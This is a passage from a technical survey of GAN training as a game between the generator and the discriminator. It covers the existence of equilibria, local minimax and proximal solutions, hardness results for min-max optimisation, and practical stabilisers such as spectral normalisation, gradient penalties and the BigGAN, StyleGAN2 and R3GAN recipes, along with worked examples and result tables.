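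The reported image scores are nevertheless much better than the baseline's. Luo and colleagues trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a strong image GAN from 2020, for seven days on each dataset.

| Dataset | Baseline FID | Best FID with controller | FID with the weakest controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.37 | 2.91 | 3.14 |
| Cats, 256 × 256 pixels | 10.48 | 8.18 | 8.42 |
| Faces, 1024 × 1024 pixels | 7.81 | 5.46 | 6.06 |

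The last column uses λ = 0.001 and a coupling of 0.0001, which in the printed algorithm shortens each step by 0.1% and adds a ten-thousandth of the opponent's gradient. Such a small change should hardly affect training, yet it accounts for most of the improvement on cats and faces. Luo and colleagues' ranges show how much the FID moved during the last day, not how much it differed between runs. Until someone repeats the comparison with several seeds, differences between runs or in the implementation are at least as plausible an explanation as the controller.

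### A leader-follower GAN for medical images

Applied work has also used a looser form of the Stackelberg idea. In *StaX-Net*, Golnari and Sanei (2026) train a GAN to turn computed tomography (CT) scans into magnetic resonance images (MRI), which show soft tissue better. The two networks share some layers, so their opposing losses could pull the shared weights in different directions. To prevent this, only the discriminator, as leader, updates the shared layers. The generator, as follower, then trains with those layers frozen and a higher learning rate.

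Golnari and Sanei consider exact best responses to require too much computation for deep networks, so each player just takes a gradient step in turn. In practice this is alternating training with a rule about which weights belong to which player. The discriminator leads, which reverses the order in unrolled GANs, and the generator's exact best response would then be mode collapse. Their generator can hardly collapse, because its loss also compares each output with the real MRI of the same patient, pixel by pixel and in local structure, and most GANs have no such paired target.

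## What the theory cannot promise (2019 to 2026)

The update rules in the earlier sections are designed to reach an equilibrium, and most of their guarantees hold only in convex-concave games or close to a solution. These guarantees leave open whether a GAN made of deep networks has an equilibrium, whether any algorithm can find one in reasonable time, whether a given update rule would reach it, and whether reaching it would improve the images. Researchers have since answered much of this, some of it only in 2026.

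### A GAN without an equilibrium

A generator that reproduces the data exactly forms an equilibrium with a constant discriminator, against which all generators do equally well. Farnia and Ozdaglar studied GANs in which no available generator matches the data in *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?* (2020). They consider this the realistic case, because designers restrict the generator with batch normalisation or limits on its weights.

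In their example, the data are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ > 1. The generator outputs wz + u with |w| ≤ 1, so its samples are always too narrow. Take the one-dimensional Wasserstein version with σ = 2. The generator closest to the data has w = 1 and u = 0, and the best critic against it is D(x) = |x|, because the data spread further from zero than the samples do. With this critic the payoff is

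L = E|x| − E|wz + u| = 1.60 − 0.80 = 0.80,

which is the true Wasserstein distance.

If the critic stays fixed, the generator gains by shifting its samples away from zero. At u = 1 the payoff falls to 0.43, although the true distance rises to 1.17. At u = 3 the payoff is −1.41. Limiting u to between −1 and 1 doesn't help. At u = 1 the best critic is |x − 2|, so the generator gains by jumping to u = −1. The best critic there is |x + 2|, so the generator then gains by jumping back to u = 1.

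In their proof, Farnia and Ozdaglar show that the best critic is convex for every allowed generator, so the average score of the samples is convex in u and has no maximum in the interior. They prove similar results for the original GAN payoff with an unrestricted discriminator, and for a Wasserstein GAN based on squared distances. But the Wasserstein version does have an equilibrium, even with a limited generator, if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce (σ < 1 and w ≥ 1).

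### Larger networks can restore it

In the example with σ = 2, a mixture of generators solves the problem. If u follows a Gaussian with variance 3 and w stays at 1, the samples have variance 1 + 3 = 4, the same as the data. A single generator with a second noise input z′ can do the same by outputting z + √3 z′.

Gidel and colleagues took up this idea in 2021 with an approximate minimax theorem for networks of limited capacity. The theorem relies on payoffs that are convex-concave in the networks' functions or distributions, though not in their weights. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) cites this work for the claim that bounded parameter sets guarantee an equilibrium.

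Bounded sets alone do not guarantee a pure equilibrium. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example L = (θ − φ)², with both players choosing values between 0 and 1. The generator minimises L by matching φ, and the discriminator maximises it by moving away from θ, so one of them can always gain by changing its value. A minimax theorem for networks also requires that averages of the available functions be available too, at least approximately. Averaging the outputs of two networks generally takes a network twice as wide, so the argument is most convincing for wide networks.

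### Local minimax points

Another response is to change the definition of a solution. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, start from L = sin(θ + φ), which has no global or local equilibrium. Both gradients equal cos(θ + φ), so an equilibrium could exist only where the sine is 1 or −1. But the generator can gain by moving in either direction when the sine is 1, and the discriminator can do the same when it is −1.

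Jin and colleagues instead define a local solution for the leader-follower game, with the generator as leader. A pair (θ*, φ*) is a local minimax point if two conditions hold:

- φ* is a local maximum of L(θ*, φ).
- For every small enough ε, θ* is a local minimum of the function max L(θ, φ′), where the maximum is over all φ′ within ε of φ*.

Every local equilibrium satisfies both conditions. So does every point with θ + φ = π/2 in the sine game, because the discriminator can cancel any small move by the generator and bring the payoff back to 1.

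With the second derivatives from the previous section, a point where both gradients vanish is a local minimax point if L_φφ is negative definite and

L_θθ − B L_φφ⁻¹ Bᵀ

is positive definite. For L = −½θ² + 2θφ − ½φ², the expression is −1 + 4 = 3, so (0, 0) qualifies although it is not an equilibrium.

Local minimax points do not always exist either. If L is continuous and the parameter sets are closed and bounded, the generator has a best choice against a discriminator that responds optimally, but that choice may not be a resting point. For example, when L = 0.2θφ − cos φ, with φ between −2π and 2π, the generator's best choice is θ = 0, where the discriminator's best responses are φ = π and φ = −π. The generator then gains by decreasing θ if the discriminator picks π, and by increasing θ if it picks −π. θ = 0 is the best choice only because the discriminator could respond either way, but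 a single discriminator can play only one response at a time. Jin and colleagues proved that local minimax points exist if, for every θ, all local maxima over φ are global and L is strongly concave around them.

They also connected the definition to gradient training. Suppose the steps are very small and the discriminator's learning rate is γ times the generator's. As γ goes to infinity, the stable resting points of gradient descent-ascent are exactly the local minimax points, apart from points where L_φφ is singular. This equivalence does not hold for a fixed γ. The exception covers every point of L = θφ, where L_φφ is zero everywhere.

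### Proximal equilibrium and proximal training

Farnia and Ozdaglar chose a definition between the two. They replace the payoff with

L_λ(θ, φ) = max_φ′ [L(θ, φ′) − λ‖D(·; φ′) − D(·; φ)‖²],

which lets the discriminator respond but charges it for moving far. An equilibrium of L_λ is called a proximal equilibrium. A very large λ forbids any response and gives back the ordinary equilibrium. With λ = 0 the discriminator responds freely, as in a Stackelberg game. Any pair that qualifies at one λ also qualifies at every smaller one.

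For L = −½θ² + 2θφ − ½φ², with the penalty simplified to λ(φ′ − φ)², we can calculate that

L_λ(θ, 0) = [2/(1 + 2λ) − ½] θ².

The bracket is non-negative up to λ = 1.5, so (0, 0) is a proximal equilibrium for those values and not for larger ones.

For Wasserstein GANs, the paper measures the distance between critics by how much their slopes differ at real data points. For the squared-distance version, it proves that the generator closest to the data is part of a proximal equilibrium with λ > 0, provided the set of best critics is convex. The ordinary Wasserstein GAN requires stricter conditions, including that the transport from data to samples moves every data point by at least some fixed distance.

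The Gaussian example with σ = 2 violates this condition, because the transport leaves the point 0 in place. There, a small shift u lowers the generator's loss by about 0.4u², and the critic's nearby response recovers only an amount of order u³/λ. The best generator and its critic are therefore not a proximal equilibrium for any λ > 0.

The corresponding algorithm, proximal training, updates the discriminator for several steps on the penalised payoff and then updates the generator against the updated discriminator. The table lists Inception scores on CIFAR-10.

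| Model | Ordinary training | Proximal training |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN with clipping, smaller network | 4.16 ± 0.15 | 4.56 ± 0.19 |
| WGAN with clipping, larger network | 2.52 ± 0.12 | 4.23 ± 0.15 |
| GAN with spectral normalisation, smaller network | 5.12 ± 0.25 | 5.72 ± 0.22 |
| GAN with spectral normalisation, larger network | 5.62 ± 0.23 | 6.12 ± 0.22 |

All four scores improved, but the proximal version used 20 discriminator steps per generator step, compared with five for ordinary training. The table includes no ordinary runs at 20 steps, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty rather than the extra computation. The largest gain is also over an unusually weak baseline.

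### How hard is it to find a solution?

Even where a solution exists, finding it may take too long. Daskalakis and colleagues studied pairs at which neither player can gain ε by moving a distance of at most δ. Suppose L has slope at most G and its gradient has Lipschitz constant ℓ. The difficulty depends on δ:

- Below ε/G, every pair qualifies, because no short move can change the payoff by ε.
- Below √(2ε/ℓ), a solution always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete once δ is at least √(ε/ℓ).
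- When δ is comparable to the size of the whole parameter set, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

With ε = 0.01 and G = ℓ = 1, the hard range starts at δ = 0.1, and solutions are guaranteed for δ up to about 0.14.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. These problems can be pictured as an enormous graph in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. If a path starts at a known node, it must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. Finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game, where the players' interests need not be opposed, is one of the hardest problems in this class. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any of these hardest problems.

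The hardness theorem holds even if G, ℓ, 1/ε and 1/δ grow only polynomially with the number of parameters d. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved unconditionally that algorithms that can only query the payoff and its gradient need a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, ℓ, G and d. By contrast, if a single non-convex loss stays between −1 and 1, minimising it to the same local standard takes on the order of ℓ/ε gradient steps, or about 100 in the example.

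These theorems had a gap that matters for GANs because they let the constraints link the two players, so that the allowed values of φ depend on θ. In a GAN, the generator's weights do not restrict the discriminator's weights.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* why the proof needs a constraint linking θ and φ. The hard games have payoffs of the form V(θ)·(θ − φ), where V can be almost any smooth operator. If the constraints keep θ and φ nearly equal, both players move in the direction −V(θ), as if they were a single point. Finding where such a point can rest is PPAD-hard. Without the constraint, θ and φ separate and the construction fails. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that coupled constraints make the problem PPAD-hard even for a bilinear payoff.

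### The 2026 results for separate constraints

Bernasconi and Castiglioni closed the gap in February 2026 by proving that the problem is still PPAD-hard when each player independently chooses d numbers between 0 and 1. Earlier hardness proofs for general games made one player imitate the other, which fails in a zero-sum game because the imitated player then gains by moving away.

Their construction encodes a logical circuit instead. Each node of the circuit has variables from both players, and it counts as 1 if these are far apart and 0 if they are close. At any solution, either all the gates work, which solves a PPAD-hard circuit problem, or some gate fails. A gate fails only if its variables are close when they should be far apart, and the failure yields a solution to a second PPAD-hard problem embedded in the gate.

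Three further results followed within eight months. In May 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that any algorithm limited to querying the payoff and its gradient needs a number of queries exponential in d, even when ε shrinks only polynomially. The result does not depend on any unproven assumption about PPAD, and it holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries.

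In June 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that the min-max problem is PPAD-hard even when the payoff is a sum of products of two variables and each variable appears in at most three terms. Bilinear payoffs, which are easy to solve under separate constraints, contain products between the two players' parameters, such as θ₁φ₁. The hard games also contain products within one player's parameters, such as θ₁θ₂.

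In October, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem is CLS-hard even when each player controls a single number. CLS is a smaller class than PPAD that also contains the problem of finding a resting point of gradient descent. Any deterministic algorithm that queries the payoff and its gradient needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries. Each further digit of accuracy can therefore take about three times as many queries, whereas on L = θφ the optimistic method needs only a fixed number of extra steps per digit. A two-parameter game is still easy at moderate accuracy, because a grid search takes on the order of 1/ε² evaluations.

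These results concern a very weak kind of solution, a point where neither player can improve its payoff to first order. Local equilibria and local minimax points inside the parameter sets all meet this condition, so finding them, where they exist, is in general at least as hard. Unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no update rule in this report, even one that uses second derivatives, can reach such a point in polynomial time in every game.

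When gradient descent minimises a single loss, the falling loss measures progress. Bernasconi and Castiglioni show that gradient descent-ascent is a pure fixed-point problem, with no such quantity to guide the search, and they see a link between this result and cycling.

Like Hazan and Koren's lower bound, these theorems concern the worst case. Their proofs rely on games built to encode logic circuits, and a GAN trained on photographs is not built that way. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but particular networks may still train successfully. Algorithms can also find local solutions in polynomial time if the payoff is concave in φ, as it is for GANs with the one-layer discriminator from the Chekhov GAN theorem.

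### Attractors that contain no solution

An update rule can also miss a solution that exists and is easy to find. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) analysed a broad class of training methods through the continuous path that they all follow when their steps become small. An attractor is a set that draws in any such path that starts nearby and keeps it there. They proved that attractors also capture the actual algorithms with arbitrarily high probability, and that some attractors contain no point where the gradients vanish. They found such attractors even in almost bilinear games with two parameters.

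Here is a game of this type that we can work out by hand:

L = θφ + c[h(θ) − h(φ)], with h(s) = s²/4 − s⁴/2 + s⁶/6 and c = 0.1.

The gradients vanish only at (0, 0), and this point is a local equilibrium, because L_θθ = 0.05 and L_φφ = −0.05 there. The term θφ makes the players circle the origin, while the small terms slowly change their distance r from it. Averaged over one turn, r changes at the rate

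−2cr(1/4 − 3r²/4 + 5r⁴/16).

The expression in brackets is zero at r² = 0.4 and r² = 2. Players who start closer than about 0.63 spiral in to the equilibrium. Players who start farther away, whether at 0.7 or at 3, end up circling it forever at a distance of about 1.41.

Extragradient steps pull the players inwards at a rate of about ηr/2. In this game, the strongest outward push is 0.4cr, or 0.04r, so a step size above roughly 0.08 removes the cycle. With smaller steps, the cycle remains. But noisy gradients require shrinking steps, which bring every method back to the same continuous path. The game does not satisfy the coherence condition of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, because the combined update points away from (0, 0) for part of the way round.

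### What trained GANs converge to

Missing the equilibrium would matter less if training found good generators elsewhere. Berard and colleagues examined trained GANs in 2019 and, according to Farnia and Ozdaglar's summary, found that state-of-the-art designs typically converge to stationary points that are not Nash equilibria. At a stationary point the gradients vanish, as they do at (0, 0) in L = −½θ² + 2θφ − ½φ².

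Farnia and Ozdaglar tested this directly. They trained GANs with either weight clipping, a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation, each on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator updates. They then froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000 steps. If the GANs had been at an equilibrium, this could not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six cases the loss fell quickly and the images got worse.

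They repeated the test with the proximal payoff at λ = 0.1, which lets the discriminator respond a little to each change. For the GANs with spectral normalisation, the loss then changed only slightly and the pictures kept their quality. The other GANs behaved similarly, except for the one with a gradient penalty on faces, whose loss still fell about a third as much as before. This fits the idea that training ends near a proximal equilibrium. The result of the first test alone could also be explained by training that had not yet converged.

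These findings weaken the case for judging a GAN by its duality gap. If θ is restricted to [−1, 1] in the same quadratic game, the gap at (0, 0) is ½, even though the generator's choice is the best it can make when it moves first. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* therefore computes the gap from L_λ instead of L. With λ = 1 and the simplified penalty, this proximal gap is zero at (0, 0).

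Nor does an equilibrium guarantee good images, given Arora and colleagues' result that a discriminator of limited size cannot detect memorised data.

### Games with a convergence guarantee

The hardness theorems leave room for guarantees in games with more structure. One approach weakens monotonicity. The weak Minty condition requires a point ω* with

F(ω)·(ω − ω*) ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(ω)‖² for every ω,

so the combined update −F may point away from ω*, but only slightly. Variants of extragradient converge to a stationary point if ρ is small compared with 1/ℓ.

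The condition does not ensure that the point is good. The game L = θφ − (c/2)θ² + (c/2)φ² from the previous section satisfies it for small c with ω* = (0, 0), where each player's choice is the worst possible given the other's. The condition is also too strict for some very small GANs. For the GAN with a two-layer generator and payoff L = φ(1 − ab), it fails near a = b = 0 and φ = 1, where ρ would have to be about 2 although ℓ is at least 1.4.

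Another approach is to look for hidden convexity. A game is hidden convex-concave if its payoff is convex-concave in the networks' outputs, though not in their weights. The payoff L = φ(1 − ab) is an example because it is linear in the product ab. This structure helps only if the players can move their outputs in every direction by changing their weights. They cannot do so at a = b = 0, where a small change in the weights hardly changes ab, so the generator is stuck. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that practical networks can similarly lose the ability to move their outputs in some directions during training, which undermines guarantees that assume this does not happen.

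In December 2025 they replaced that assumption with conditions on the networks themselves. Their payoff has the form

L = I₁(outputs of network 1) + I₂(both outputs) − I₃(outputs of network 2),

where I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex and I₂ is bilinear. Both networks have two layers, a smooth activation function and random Gaussian starting weights. If an equilibrium exists and the networks are wide enough, alternating gradient descent-ascent converges to it exponentially fast, with high probability.

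The proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which for the generator is

‖∇_θ L(θ, φ)‖² ≥ 2μ[L(θ, φ) − min_θ′ L(θ′, φ)].

The generator's gradient can then vanish only at a best response. If the same holds for the discriminator, every stationary point is an equilibrium. In these networks, μ depends on the smallest singular value of the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Wide networks with random initial weights start with this value well above zero. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis bound the total distance the weights move during training and show that it is too short for the value to fall close to zero. Their argument relies on alternating steps, because simultaneous steps can diverge in games of this kind.

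The required width is of order n³/d, ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that would be about 40 billion hidden units. Ordinary training of a single network needs a width of order n. The theorem also excludes the ReLU activation, although Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis expect they can extend it. They acknowledge that practical networks are usually much deeper than those the theorem covers.

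The form of the payoff excludes most GANs too. In the theorem, each network processes its own fixed data and only their outputs interact. In a GAN, the discriminator processes the generator's samples, so the payoff contains D(G(z; θ); φ), which is not bilinear in the two outputs unless the discriminator is linear. The plain Wasserstein payoff also lacks strongly convex terms. The result is an advance for zero-sum games between neural networks, but it does not prove that any image GAN in this report converges.

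## Why practice took another route (2018 to 2026)

Optimistic, extragradient and leader-follower rules change how the generator and discriminator are updated. The image GANs that set records from 2018 on mostly kept ordinary Adam steps and limited the discriminator instead. Two such limits, both published in early 2018, required less computation than most of the new update rules and worked on large datasets.

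### Spectral normalisation

Each layer of a discriminator multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The matrix can stretch a vector by at most σ(W), its largest singular value. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divide every weight matrix by this number:

W̄ = W / σ(W).

No layer can then stretch its input, and neither can common activation functions such as ReLU. The whole discriminator is therefore 1-Lipschitz, which is what weight clipping and the WGAN-GP penalty try to achieve. (For convolutional layers, the bound holds only up to a fixed constant.)

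Computing σ(W) exactly at every step would be slow, so the method keeps a vector u for each layer and refines it with one round of power iteration per update:

v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖
u = Wv / ‖Wv‖
σ(W) ≈ uᵀWv.

For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, whose norm is 3, a starting vector with equal weight on both directions gives an estimate of 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. The network's weights change little from one update to the next, so one round per update is enough. In the experiments, the true norm of the normalised layers stayed between about 1 and 1.05.

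Dividing a matrix by one number preserves the ratios between its singular values, whereas weight clipping changes them. Miyato and colleagues found that clipping leaves the early layers with only a few large singular values, so the discriminator uses only a few features of the image. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, using the same convolutional design for all methods.

| Discriminator limit | Inception score | FID |
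|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 |
| WGAN-GP | 6.68 | 40.2 |
| Gradient penalty with the standard GAN loss | 6.93 | 37.7 |
| Orthonormal regularisation | 7.40 | 29.0 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.42 | 29.3 |
| Spectral normalisation with hinge loss | 7.58 | 25.5 |

The hinge loss stops rewarding the discriminator once a real sample scores above 1 or a generated one below −1. Orthonormal regularisation, which pushes all singular values towards 1, did as well as spectral normalisation here, but on ImageNet it stopped improving early.

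Spectral normalisation also worked across a wider range of training settings than WGAN-GP. Miyato and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate, momentum and discriminator steps, and WGAN-GP failed to train good models with the three most aggressive. On 48-pixel images, spectral normalisation took only slightly longer than an unmodified GAN. WGAN-GP was much slower because it differentiates through a gradient.

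CIFAR-10 scores did not clearly favour either approach. With residual networks, spectral normalisation reached an Inception score of 8.22 after 100,000 generator updates. In Gidel and colleagues' experiments, ExtraAdam reached 7.90 after 500,000 updates, or 8.47 with averaging. But Miyato and colleagues also used spectral normalisation to train a single generator and discriminator on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where GANs without normalisation collapsed at the start. None of the papers on optimistic or extragradient steps had a comparable result.

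### The zero-centred gradient penalty

The DRAGAN and WGAN-GP penalties push the discriminator's slope towards 1. Mescheder and colleagues pushed it towards 0, with either of two penalties:

R1 = (γ/2) E_x[‖∇ₓ D(x; φ)‖²], averaged over real samples
R2 = the same expression, averaged over generated samples.

Here D is the raw score before the sigmoid. The target slope is 0 because a generator that already matches the data should stay where it is, and any remaining slope pushes it away. Images probably lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. Without a penalty, the payoff doesn't prevent the discriminator from sloping at right angles to that surface, because there are no data on either side.

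In the one-parameter GAN that defeats DRAGAN and WGAN-GP, the discriminator D(x) = φx has slope φ everywhere, so both penalties equal γφ²/2. With the Wasserstein payoff and the sign of φ reversed, the game is

L = θφ − (γ/2)φ²,

and simultaneous gradient steps become

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηφₜ
φₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηγ)φₜ + ηθₜ.

For γ below 2, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium in the long run by

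1 − ηγ + η².

At η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the factor is 0.91, which leaves 0.00008 of the squared distance after 100 steps. Optimistic steps leave 0.36. Their pull towards the equilibrium is proportional to η² and the penalty's to η, so the penalty pulls much harder when steps are small. The equilibrium stays at (0, 0) because the penalty's gradient is zero at φ = 0.

The penalty also handles noise better than extragradient steps do. If the generator's gradient has independent noise of variance σ² and γ = 1, the expected squared distance settles at about 0.16σ² for η = 0.1 and 0.015σ² for η = 0.01. With extragradient steps, it settles near σ² in both cases. Hsieh and colleagues needed a larger trial step to get a similar reduction, and their method computes twice as many gradients.

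A stronger penalty is not always better. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears and the factor is 0.81, but at γ = 10 the factor rises to 0.98 because the discriminator responds too slowly to guide the generator.

Mescheder and colleagues extended the result to general GANs. At an equilibrium where the discriminator is flat around the data, and leaving out changes of weights that do not affect the networks' outputs, the Jacobian of F has the rows

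(0, B) and (−Bᵀ, Q).

The matrix Q is positive definite because of the penalty and the curvature of the loss. Let (u, v) be an eigenvector of length 1. The contributions of B and −Bᵀ to the real part of its eigenvalue cancel, which leaves v*Qv, where v* is the conjugate transpose of v. This is positive unless v = 0. If v = 0, the second row gives Bᵀu = 0, so changing the generator in the direction u would not affect the discriminator's gradient. The theorem assumes that every change in the generator does affect this gradient, so u would also have to be 0, which is impossible for an eigenvector. All real parts are therefore positive, and the players converge at a linear rate if they start close enough and the learning rate is small enough. The damping acts directly only on the discriminator, but the rotation transfers it to the generator.

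The theorem assumes that some generator reproduces the data exactly, which Farnia and Ozdaglar consider unrealistic, and its guarantee is only local. In Mescheder and colleagues' comparison, consensus optimisation has the same kind of local guarantee, so theory gave no reason to prefer the penalty. But the penalty is simpler, because it needs second derivatives of only the discriminator. In their image experiments, GANs without a penalty soon collapsed, whereas those with R1 trained stably on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

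### Three influential recipes

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained BigGAN, the largest GAN of its time, on ImageNet with 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialised chips (*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*). StyleGAN2, released a year later, became the usual starting point for generating faces and similar subjects. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) built R3GAN, a simplified design, by removing parts from StyleGAN2 and modernising the rest (*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*).

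| | BigGAN | StyleGAN2 | R3GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Hinge | Non-saturating | Relativistic |
| Optimiser | Adam, β₁ = 0 | Adam, β₁ = 0 | Adam, β₁ = 0 |
| Main stabiliser | Spectral normalisation of both networks | R1 | R1 and R2 |
| Generator used for sampling | Moving average | Moving average | Moving average |

All three use a moving average of the generator's weights, which is related to the averaging theorem but not covered by it. None uses momentum, which fits the trend Gidel and colleagues noticed when they proposed negative momentum. BigGAN also takes two discriminator steps per generator step, and its basic version gives the discriminator four times the generator's learning rate, in line with the two time-scale rule. None of the three uses an optimistic or extragradient step, a mixture of networks, past opponents or a second-order correction to the players' gradients.

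Huang and colleagues credit negative momentum with improving the dynamics of GAN training, but they set momentum to zero because the best negative value would be "another challenging hyperparameter" to tune.

### How BigGAN collapsed

Most of BigGAN's improvement came from larger batches and wider layers. Making the batches eight times as large reduced an earlier design's FID on ImageNet from 18.65 to 12.39, and making the layers 50% wider reduced it to 9.54. But larger models became unstable, and every final ImageNet setting eventually collapsed, typically after 150,000 to 200,000 iterations.

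Brock and colleagues tried several ways to prevent training collapse. Just before a collapse, the largest singular values of some generator layers exploded, but capping them did not help. R1 at its default weight of 10 did stop the collapse, but it lowered the Inception score by 45%. At a weight of 1, it still lowered the score by 20%. They decided to let the models collapse and keep a copy saved shortly before, which required no new algorithm.

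Their other tests bear more directly on the theory. The discriminator remained stable when they froze the generator, but when they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed at once and drove the discriminator's loss, usually between 0 and 3, above 300. A generator at a pure equilibrium could not gain by training against a fixed discriminator, so these models were far from equilibrium, although they produced the best ImageNet pictures of their time. Farnia and Ozdaglar later got a similar result with smaller GANs.

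Lowering only the discriminator's learning rate also caused immediate collapse. Lowering the generator's rate delayed collapse, in some cases by more than 100,000 iterations, but the images stopped improving. This agrees with the leader-follower view, in which the discriminator must keep up with the generator. However, extra discriminator steps either had no effect or also stopped the images from improving.

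Some of the instability in GAN training has causes that the game-theoretic models leave out. BigGAN's discriminator classified more than 98% of its training images correctly but only 50 to 55% of new ones, so it had memorised the training set. On a dataset of 292 million images, training remained stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations. An update rule that removes rotation would not stop a discriminator from memorising. Many tests of game-theoretic methods used the Wasserstein loss, but BigGAN did not train stably with it for more than a few thousand iterations, even with a gradient penalty.

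### R3GAN

R3GAN replaces the usual loss with a relativistic one, which Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed in 2018. With s for the discriminator's raw score, the payoff is

L(θ, φ) = −E_{x,z}[log(1 + exp(s(G(z; θ); φ) − s(x; φ)))].

With the relativistic loss, the discriminator is trained to score each real image above the generated image paired with it. With the ordinary loss, a generator can do well by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and generated images, even if they all look alike. Comparing pairs removes this shortcut. Sun and colleagues had already shown that the relativistic loss has no bad local minima of this kind.

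That result does not guarantee that gradient steps will reach the good minimum. On the one-parameter GAN, the relativistic loss gives the same gradients as the ordinary one, so the players circle the equilibrium instead of converging. Huang and colleagues therefore added R1 and R2 and extended the local convergence proof to the new loss.

They tested the parts separately with a small residual network on stacked MNIST. With R1 alone, training soon diverged under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss, for every penalty weight from 0.1 to 100. With both penalties, the generator covered 693 of the 1,000 classes under the ordinary loss and all of them under the relativistic loss. Either penalty is enough for the local theorem, but early in training real and generated images are far apart, and a penalty on real images does little to limit the discriminator's slopes around generated ones.

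The proof and the loss accounted for only a small part of R3GAN's success with photographs. The table shows the FID on 256-pixel faces as Huang and colleagues changed the design, with roughly the same number of parameters throughout.

| Design | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| With the relativistic loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| With modern residual blocks | 9.95 |
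| With wider, grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

The loss and penalties improved the FID by 0.81, and the new network design improved it by another 4.60. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss allowed them to change the design, but they did not train the new design with the old loss, so the table does not show whether this is true.

With longer training and tuned settings, the final model reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It still needed tuning, with the penalty weight starting at 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and at 150 for the faces, a 3,000-fold difference. The results have no error bars because a run took days or weeks.

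### How much was tuning?

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) suspected that many published improvements came from tuning. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, they compared seven GAN losses using the same network design, the Adam optimiser and four small datasets. For each combination of loss and dataset, they tried 100 random settings, then retrained the best one with 50 different seeds. The study took the equivalent of almost seven years on one graphics processor. The table shows the mean FIDs for four of the losses.

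| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |

"Are GANs Created Equal?" concluded that most of the models reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats the non-saturating loss from 2014. The results support the second conclusion better than the first. On faces, WGAN-GP beat the non-saturating loss by 25 points, far more than the spread between seeds, but on MNIST it was the worst of the four models compared here.

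The study's most useful lesson is that unequal tuning can make one method look better than another. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the FID of a random setting follows a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10. The best of 5 settings will average about 48 and the best of 100 about 35. Researchers who try 100 settings of their own method and 5 of the baseline will therefore report, on average, a false improvement of about 13 points. Lucic and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of scores for a fixed tuning budget instead of the best score.

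Few tests of game-theoretic update rules meet that standard. Gidel and colleagues tuned the learning rate for all their methods, and Daskalakis and colleagues ran dozens of seeds, but others compared single runs or took baselines from older papers. Lucic and colleagues did not test any of these rules, so their results give reason to doubt small improvements but do not show that the rules fail.

*A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) followed with a similar comparison of stabilisers and reported that training a GAN still took a "non-trivial amount of 'tricks'". By 2022, researchers could combine such tricks using a common library, *StudioGAN*, which offered 7 network designs, 4 adversarial losses and 12 kinds of regularisation, enough to rebuild 30 published GANs. Its list of components has no category for update rules.

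### Diffusion models take over

A diffusion model is trained to take a real image with a known amount of noise added and predict either the clean image or the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. The training loss is an ordinary squared error, so training involves no opponent, rotation or equilibrium to find.

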